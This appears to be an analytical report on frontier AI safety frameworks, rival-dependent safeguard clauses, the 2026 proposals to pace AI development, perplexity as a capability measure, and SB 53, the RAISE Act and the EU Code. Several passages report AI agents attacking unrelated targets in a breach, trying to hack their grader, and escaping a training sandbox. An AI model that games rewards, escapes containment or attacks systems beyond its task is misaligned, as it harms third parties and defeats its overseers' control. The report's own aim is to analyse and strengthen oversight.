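Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that finds the danger too high and then justifies going ahead would cause far less alarm than an actual pause. But they knew about the escape clause and had never thought a pause very likely, so they believe less was lost than the headlines suggested.

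They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused when required, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and offered something in return. They prefer the third option, though it doesn't remove the temptation they see in using the escape clause. Anthropic can still argue from marginal risk under version 3.0, but it must disclose more and get approval from the board and the Trust, which protects against a self-serving argument.

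They also credit Anthropic for keeping its existing safeguards and for covering models it uses internally as well as those it sells. They welcome the general upleveling promise as support for a "race to the top" and would like other companies to copy it. But they think Anthropic could easily have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They compare the new system to a student marking his own homework, because the company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

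In their view, whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other developers do next. Many of those developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now copy its weaker commitments without copying its Risk Reports.

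## Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have no clause as explicit as section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework or Appendix A of Anthropic's, but they consider other developers' models when they judge how dangerous a model is or whether its safeguards are good enough. A rival's release can therefore change what these companies require of themselves without anyone invoking a clause.

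### Google DeepMind on safeguards that others do not adopt

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" in its overview. It adds that some safeguards lose much of their social value if developers do not apply them broadly, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

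Google DeepMind makes the same point about protecting model weights from theft. For each capability threshold, it recommends a security level on RAND's five-level scale. The recommendations range from slightly above level 2, for a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, to level 4, for a model that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI at about the same cost as the team. Google DeepMind believes these recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them, and it stresses that the whole field must adopt level 4.

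The argument is strongest for theft. Suppose five companies have models that can automate AI research, and four of them protect the weights at level 4 while the fifth stays at level 2. A foreign intelligence service will steal from the fifth. The other four will have spent heavily and slowed their own researchers, but the service will still have a roughly similar model.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind stops short of promising the safeguards only if other developers adopt them too. The overview of the previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), contains the same passage, apart from the spelling of "organisations", and also stops short of that condition. The passage is best read as a general reservation. It explains why the company might one day do less than it recommends, but it specifies no trigger and does not commit the company either to following its recommendations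 or to departing from them.

### How rivals' models enter Google DeepMind's decisions

The criteria for accepting risk are more important. When a model reaches one of the misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind may release it if safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In judging this, the company considers, among other things, the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

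Google DeepMind's provision is in substance a relaxing clause, and closely resembles the baseline factor OpenAI uses in ordinary release decisions. Its trigger is narrower than the one in OpenAI's section 4.3, since a model that a rival has built but not released does not count. However, Google DeepMind does not promise to confirm the facts rigorously, to announce that a rival's model affected the decision, or to stay more protective than the rival. In its example, the rival's safeguards are less effective than Google's, which suggests that the company expects its own safeguards to remain more effective, but it does not make this a condition. It leaves the decision to an unidentified "appropriate governance function".

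A rival's release cannot change whether Google DeepMind considers a model dangerous. The company says in a footnote that its misuse thresholds measure additional harm against a baseline "without generative AI". A model that crosses one of the higher thresholds therefore needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, however many similar models are on the market. If that argument relied on a rival's model, the safety case would presumably record this, but the company has no duty to publish the safety case.

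Google DeepMind does not consider other developers' models in its deployment criteria for AI research and misalignment. This is sensible, since marginal-risk reasoning barely applies to loss of control. But for security in both areas, the company may accept less than the recommended level of protection if it judges the lower level adequate, for example because it would "match or exceed" the security of other models with similar capabilities.

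That phrase also appears in Anthropic's matching clauses, but there it adds to what the company must do, while here it lets Google DeepMind do less. If Google DeepMind recommended security level 4 and its rivals were at level 2, it could match them and call level 2 adequate. This is defensible for theft, because thieves could get a similar model elsewhere. But Google DeepMind notes that security also guards against a model copying its own weights out of the company, and other developers' poor security is irrelevant to that risk. Google DeepMind also does not specify whether it would compare itself with the best-protected similar model, the worst-protected or the average.

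Google DeepMind's wording on rivals changed only slightly between September 2025 and April 2026. In version 3.0, it prefaced its conditions for accepting risk with "for example", which left room for accepting a model on other grounds. It removed those words in version 3.1, so the conditions now read more like requirements. It also extended the comparison with other models to a new, lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which covers significant but not severe harm.

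### The comparison built into Meta's 2025 thresholds

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) covered only catastrophic outcomes that were "net new", meaning that they could not currently be brought about at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost with "existing tools and resources". A model reached the top threshold, Critical, only if an attack scenario "would not occur without this particular model" and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The threshold below it, High, covered models that gave attackers significant uplift, or help with the key tasks.

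Meta described measuring uplift by giving one group of people the model and comparing their performance with that of a control group that has only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models".

Suppose Meta tests whether small teams with little training can complete a difficult laboratory procedure needed to make a known biological weapon. Using only what is already available, 5% of teams succeed, and adding Meta's new model raises this to 40%. The uplift is 35 percentage points, so Meta rates the model High and cannot release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. A month later, a rival publishes a model with which 38% of teams succeed. Meta then repeats the study, this time giving the control group the rival's model as well.

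| | Control group succeeds | Group with Meta's model succeeds | Uplift | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 5% | 40% | 35 points | High ("Do not release") |
| After the rival's release | 38% | 40% | 2 points | Moderate ("Release") |

Meta's model is as dangerous as it was a month earlier, but under Meta's own definition it is no longer High. Meta therefore has not had to find that the rival was careless, and it has no exception to announce. The rival's safeguards still matter indirectly, because if the rival's model refused most of the dangerous questions, the control group would get less help from it and the baseline would rise by less.

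Another problem with the Critical threshold was that, if both companies used Meta's definition, Meta and a rival could each release a model that was enough for a previously impossible attack, and neither model would be Critical. If the two models came out at about the same time, the attack would occur without Meta's model, because the attacker could use the rival's, and it would occur without the rival's for the same reason.

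A rival's release could even lead Meta to remove a danger from its framework. An outcome was no longer net new once existing tools could bring it about, and Meta had said that it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria. Removing one would at least have required a visible edit. Meta's glossary also defined frontier AI as models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which would have excluded a dangerous model slightly behind the best rival's. Elsewhere, though, Meta included models that only matched the most advanced ones.

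The approach has a reasonable motive, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding Meta's model protects hardly anyone and deprives legitimate users of something useful. But in the same document Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly, and nobody can recall published weights. If the rival in the example sold access to its model and fixed the problem six months later, the baseline would fall back towards 5%, but copies of Meta's model would still circulate.

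### Meta's revision of April 2026

Meta has since fixed most of this in version 2, dated April 7, 2026, which it renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. In the example, the comparison is again with the 5% of teams that succeed without AI, so the rival's release does not lower the rating.

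Meta kept parts of the old approach. A model can still reach Critical by "uniquely" enabling a scenario, although Meta dropped the sentence about what would happen without that model. Meta's definition of an uplift study also still lets the control group use existing AI models. In the example, such a study would find 2 points of uplift, while the net-new criterion would give 35. Meta does not explain how it would reconcile the two, but the larger figure seems the better reading because Meta deliberately rewrote the criterion.

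Meta's framework also no longer excludes a model for lagging behind a rival's. It now covers any new model that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations or is probably at least as advanced as one Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

Other changes in version 2 appear to loosen Meta's commitments. The measure for High models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for Critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change for High models is partly one of label, since Meta already had to reduce their risk to a moderate level under the 2025 text. But Meta became stricter on the narrower matter of rivals, six weeks after Anthropic had made more of its future safeguards depend on competitors.

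### Microsoft, xAI, Amazon and Shanghai AI Lab

Microsoft still uses a moving baseline. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), assessors consider how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, "including currently available open-weights models". Their conclusion can affect whether the model's risk is rated low, medium, high or critical. Only high and critical ratings require further review and mitigations.

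Open-weight models are a more defensible baseline than a rival's commercial service because their developers cannot withdraw them. Each open-weight release from a company such as Moonshot can give Microsoft's assessors another model to take into account, without their having to judge whether that company's safeguards are adequate. However, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and it makes no exception for what rivals do. The comparison matters earlier, when a high baseline might keep a model from being rated high.

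xAI has removed the wording that came closest to a comparison. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, and again in December in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company reserved the right to let its models answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". xAI probably had search engines in mind. But an answer that a rival's chatbot gives to anyone who asks is easily available too, so a careless rival could have widened the exception.

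xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, no longer contains the exception and does not tie safeguards to other developers' models. xAI may still consider those models when making decisions. The company promises to proceed only if the risks are "acceptable", and it has dropped the numerical limits of the earlier versions, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. Without such limits, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a rival's release had influenced a decision.

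The evidence on Amazon is thinner. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is built around what the company calls Critical Capability Thresholds, and Williams and colleagues found only a passing reference to "existing tools" in it, which is at most a weak built-in comparison.

| Developer | Date of document | Wording | Type of clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 17, 2026 | "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" | Relaxing, as one factor in release decisions; general reservation in the overview |
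| Meta | February 3, 2025 | "with existing tools and resources" | Built-in comparison with a moving baseline |
| Meta | April 7, 2026 | "without access to general-purpose AI" | Built-in comparison with a mostly fixed baseline |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "including currently available open-weights models" | Built-in comparison with a moving baseline |
| xAI | December 30, 2025 | "already readily and easily available" | Possible built-in comparison for single requests |
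| xAI | June 30, 2026 | None | None |
| Amazon | In force in October 2025 | "existing tools" | At most a weak built-in comparison |

Shanghai AI Lab was the only Chinese organisation in Williams and colleagues' count. They did not name it among the developers that refer to competitors' models, but they gave their total as a minimum, so its omission is only weak evidence that its framework contains no such language.

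METR's December 2025 list included no Chinese companies. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek can raise the baseline for an American developer, which can invoke its clause in response. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had made a comparable commitment to respond if an American developer showed restraint.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Developers commonly compare their models with what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of these developers belong to, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that published thresholds are typically based on how much a model helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources". The effect of such a threshold depends on whether those resources include other companies' AI. Google DeepMind excludes generative AI from the baseline for its misuse thresholds, and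 Meta now largely does the same, while Microsoft includes at least open-weight models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a choice between static historical standards and assessments of marginal risk. The Forum says static standards offer consistency and clarity, but warns that they could put a developer at a disadvantage, depending on what others do.

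A fixed baseline is less of a disadvantage to a developer than it might seem, because the developer can still consider rivals at a later stage, as Google DeepMind does. The developer first assesses whether its model is dangerous compared with a world without such AI. If it is, somebody has to argue that releasing it is acceptable anyway. If the baseline instead moves as rivals release their models, the model may never be classed as dangerous, and nobody has to make that argument.

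A developer could also publish both results, which in the Meta example would be 35 points of uplift over a world without AI and 2 points over the tools now available. Outsiders could then see how much the decision depended on the rival and, over several releases, how far the total risk had risen. Meta already promises to include the test results of comparable models in the preparedness report it publishes for each frontier release, so adding the second figure would take little extra work.

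## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

The clauses in safety frameworks leave each developer to decide separately how to respond to the others. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that the main developers slow down together under common rules. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. The rules would take effect only if rivals or governments joined, but both companies also slowed some of their own work without waiting.

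### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive opened the discussion on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and Amodei feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed him because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

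Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

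His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
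3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, allowing for the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Amodei said no company could take the other two steps alone. He also warned that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. He was referring partly to antitrust law.

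Embedded evaluators could also make the matching clauses easier to use by supplying the evidence about competitors that Anthropic expects to lack. A group with access to several companies could check claims that those companies would not let a rival inspect. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

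### The waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait a set time after training a new frontier model before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but Anthropic adopted 14. He said Anthropic might lengthen the period over time, and that even a short delay prevents developers from immediately using a new model to work on the next generation.

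During a waiting period, staff can continue their research with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they would do what would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back just over two days. A 60-day wait would set them back 10 days, and a 90-day wait 15. If the new model doubled their speed, the delays would be 7, 30 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays research only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when models are rapidly improving one another, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development.

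On these assumptions, Anthropic gives up very little by running the trial. The trial could still be useful if staff spend the two weeks looking for signs of misalignment before the model starts writing code for its successor. But it is not evidence that Anthropic would accept a 90-day delay while its rivals accepted none.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

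Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress on safety and security by January. As The Straits Times and Constantin describe the measures, Anthropic did not reserve the right to resume early if a rival pulled ahead, or make the delay depend on a similar step by OpenAI or Google.

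In Constantin's summary, the waiting period applies to any model that "advances the frontier". It depends on rivals only if the frontier means the best model anyone has built, rather than the best Anthropic has built. In that case, a competitor's breakthrough could exempt Anthropic's next model from the wait, just when Anthropic would be most eager to catch up. A published rule should define which frontier it means.

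These actions are less firm than a clause in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic can end them without amending anything. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and described Anthropic's actions as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. They also show that a company can slow down without a commitment to do so, since Anthropic was delaying a major training run on its own nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

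### Did Appendix A require the delay?

Constantin reports that, weeks before the second essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic therefore appears to have a "highly capable" model. Neither promise to delay in Appendix A had applied before, because both require Anthropic to have such a model.

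The remaining conditions concern Anthropic's rivals. It would be hard to establish that Anthropic is clearly in the lead, since Amodei has said that the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also struggle to find strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company over the summer.

Appendix A probably did not require the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic had acted "proactively" rather than presenting the delay as a duty. The case is a mildly encouraging sign of Anthropic's willingness to slow down, but it is not evidence that the matching clauses work.

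### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

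The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for it, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that crossed it. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His description fits until someone sets the first limit, but it would be too harsh after that, because a limit that may rise later can still stop a developer in the meantime.

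Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. Taken literally, the commitment has no exception for rivals, so OpenAI would have to stop even if a careless competitor went ahead. But in the rest of the proposal, OpenAI argued that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, which suggests that it does not intend to observe the limits alone for long.

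In September, OpenAI unilaterally stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The pause did not depend on what anyone else did.

| Measure | Status by early December 2026 | Does it depend on other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Begun | No |
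| Anthropic's 14-day wait | On trial | Apparently not, unless "frontier" means the best model anywhere |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | In force until at least January | No, it depends on Anthropic's own safety progress |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Recommended by Amodei | A law would impose the speed limit on all developers |
| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |
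| OpenAI's September pause | Carried out | No |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Proposed by OpenAI | Yes, the labs would have to agree on them |

The companies have so far taken only short measures, each acting alone, while the measures that could slow the industry for a year or more all need other participants.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

Companies that agree to a limit need a way to tell when somebody has reached it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, how well a model predicts is the most important thing to measure.

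A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. To measure perplexity, a tester runs the model on text it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the average loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

and the perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them would be 4. On average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores. As Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains, OpenAI in practice reports the logarithm, *L*, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss.

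OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and those models. A limit on this scale would have to be precise, because small differences in loss can go with very large differences in ability.

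The proposal had support from people who work on verification. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Another METR employee, speaking personally, thought it was much better than limiting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Pachocki also accepted a disadvantage in publishing the scores, which gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

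### Kaplan's answer

On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

His main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, and developers then improve a model by reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's history supports this. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, despite being a far more capable product. If the industry had capped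 perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could have made nearly all its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the rule. The cap would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining scores began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

A company that reached the cap could therefore stop pretraining and put its computing power into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can learn to get the reward without doing the task. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the system grading them, so a cap that encouraged more of this training could worsen the problem that prompted the proposal.

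A developer can also change its score without changing what its model can do. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-character file is 200. If the developer's software splits the file into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.80. If it uses longer tokens and splits the file into 200, the average is 1.00, and the same model looks much less advanced. Testers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but the score would still depend on the choice of text. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so a developer could pick harder files to stay within a limit.

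This can happen without any dishonesty. Each company measures on its own private code, so their scales are not comparable, as Kaplan noted. Mowshowitz had raised similar problems before Kaplan replied, but still thought the scores were useful for tracking one company's models over time. He also complained that Anthropic preferred to test capabilities directly but had not named a specific measure.

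### Why promises about rivals need a common measure

A company can carry out a six-week delay without knowing how far its rivals have progressed, but it needs that information to keep a promise to stop at a certain level if they do the same.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree not to train below a loss of 0.70. OpenAI then reports 0.72, measured on its own code, and Anthropic reports 0.69, measured on its own. Anthropic seems to have broken the agreement, but its code might just be more repetitive and its model weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI could honestly conclude that Anthropic had cheated and resume training, and Anthropic would honestly believe that OpenAI had abandoned the deal for no reason. Under a relaxing clause, the same mistake would give a company grounds to weaken its safeguards.

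Existing commitments also lack a way to measure rivals' progress. Anthropic's promise to wait applies while it has a significant lead, and OpenAI's Charter pledge depends on how close a rival is to AGI. Each company now judges the others' progress mostly from their public products, which can be months behind what those rivals have built.

Evaluators embedded in several companies could run one secret set of tests on every company's best model and tell the other companies only whether it had exceeded the limit. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post included embedded evaluators, while OpenAI's two essays lacked outside checks. The tests would have to cover models after reinforcement learning, and the companies would need to agree on which abilities to count. They might disagree for good reasons, since one company's models may be best at writing software and another's at biology. A developer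 might also submit a weaker version of its model for testing, though evaluators with real access to its systems would have a fair chance of noticing.

### The September talks and Google's position

In September it became public that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also talking to one another about safety. Talks are far from an agreement on pace, but the companies would need to talk to settle on a measure. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Altman said developers had also agreed to establish common standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and he thought a discussion of perplexity could help with that. Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

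Google's position is less clear. Its Frontier Safety Framework includes a reservation about safeguards that others do not adopt, which is an argument for common rules. But on November 29, the day before Amodei asked for a limit on AI improving AI, Google DeepMind credited that process for recent gains in its Gemini models. Neither statement commits Google to slowing down or rules it out.

An agreement on pace would be fragile without Google. If Anthropic and OpenAI each waited 90 days and Google were two months behind, Google could catch up with or overtake them during a single wait. Both would know this before signing, and would probably insist that Google join or that there be a law. China raises the same problem on a larger scale. Amodei argues that export controls and America's existing advantage leave room for reasonable precautions, but he also says democracies must not let authoritarian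 states build powerful AI first.

### Do the proposals serve the companies that made them?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and favoured regulation. He questioned whether the industry should police itself, and whether anyone should trust Amodei with so much power over that question.

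Amodei had anticipated part of this. In his first essay, he acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, and replied that the company had tried to put prudence ahead of profit. In the second, he said Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also argued that a leading company can raise standards at other companies. Anthropic tells recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

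Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's record mixed because the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. He points out that staying in the lead to set a good example also speeds up the race, and that Amodei admits a company can set this example from second place. That admission weakens the case for leading, though Amodei says the example is more influential when the leader sets it.

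Whether a slowdown would favour the leader depends on its form. Anthropic's six-week delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage because no other company has to wait. An equal waiting period for every company would roughly preserve their order, which favours the leader, although it would also prevent the leader from immediately using its better model to widen the gap. A ceiling on capability would let slower companies catch up while the leader waited to show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic, which Karpf judged to be ahead, proposed limiting the pace of development, which would tend to preserve its position, while OpenAI proposed a ceiling that could help it catch up. This may be a coincidence, and both rules could reduce risk whatever the motive.

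Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, but on the morning of November 30 they were up about 8%, according to The Straits Times. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price may have risen for other reasons.

Amodei's plan partly answers Karpf's question about who should set the pace, since Congress would write the speed limit and outside evaluators would check compliance. Until that happens, Anthropic decides for itself whether 14 days is long enough and whether it has made enough progress to resume training in January.

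## What the law requires and forbids

Developers wrote these clauses as voluntary policy, but some developers now have a legal duty to follow a published safety framework, which affects what they may do when a rival is careless. Antitrust law also limits what rivals may agree to do together, even for safety.

### The duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to "comply with" it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and protects its model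 weights.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company that promises little has little to comply with. It can also change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This apparently lets it lower a safeguard on June 1 and explain why on July 1. The law contains no test of whether the justification is good.

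The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly identical duties, though developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, only the attorney general, not a competitor or a member of the public, can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework.

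The European Union goes further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety chapter that sets out one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

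| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| Duty when the framework changes | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Explain how and why in a changelog, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days |
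| Level of risk at which a developer may not proceed | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the developer's framework | Any level the provider has not determined to be acceptable, under criteria it must justify |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

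The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million.

### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

In California and New York, a developer could probably lower its safeguards lawfully in response to a rival doing the same, as long as it did so openly. If its legally required framework contained a clause allowing this, using the clause would comply with the framework. If not, the developer could amend the framework and cite the rival's conduct as justification.

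A developer could not legally keep a strict framework on its website while secretly using weaker safeguards. Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule applies beyond the required framework, so a developer could break the law by secretly weakening a filter described in a voluntary policy while telling the public that the filter was unchanged.

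The two statutes do disregard rivals' models in one part of their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition leaves out the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore ignore the risk of its model explaining a dangerous technique if a textbook already explains it, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. Google DeepMind and Meta now use the same kind of fixed baseline, although the statutes' baseline could weaken if somebody copied the chatbot's answer onto an ordinary website.

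But this exclusion only determines which risks the framework has to address. When deciding how strong its safeguards must be, a developer could still argue that a rival's release had made a filter less useful.

### Other providers' models under the EU Code

Under the EU Code, a provider may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code contains no general exception for a provider whose rivals have already released a model just as dangerous.

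In the earlier example, a developer's model has an absolute risk of 3% but a marginal risk of only half a percentage point, because a rival has already released a similar model. The developer might say that only the half a percentage point stems from its model. The more natural reading is that the full 3% does, because an attack planned with the model stems from it even if the attacker could have used another. The Code also directs signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

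Competitors' models can still affect the assessment. The Code suggests that signatories study the capabilities of other models on the market when gathering background information, and they must consider the information they gather when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptability. A provider could therefore try to build marginal risk into its criteria, but it would have to justify them and explain in detail to the AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable. Voluntary policies do not guarantee that a regulator will see this reasoning.

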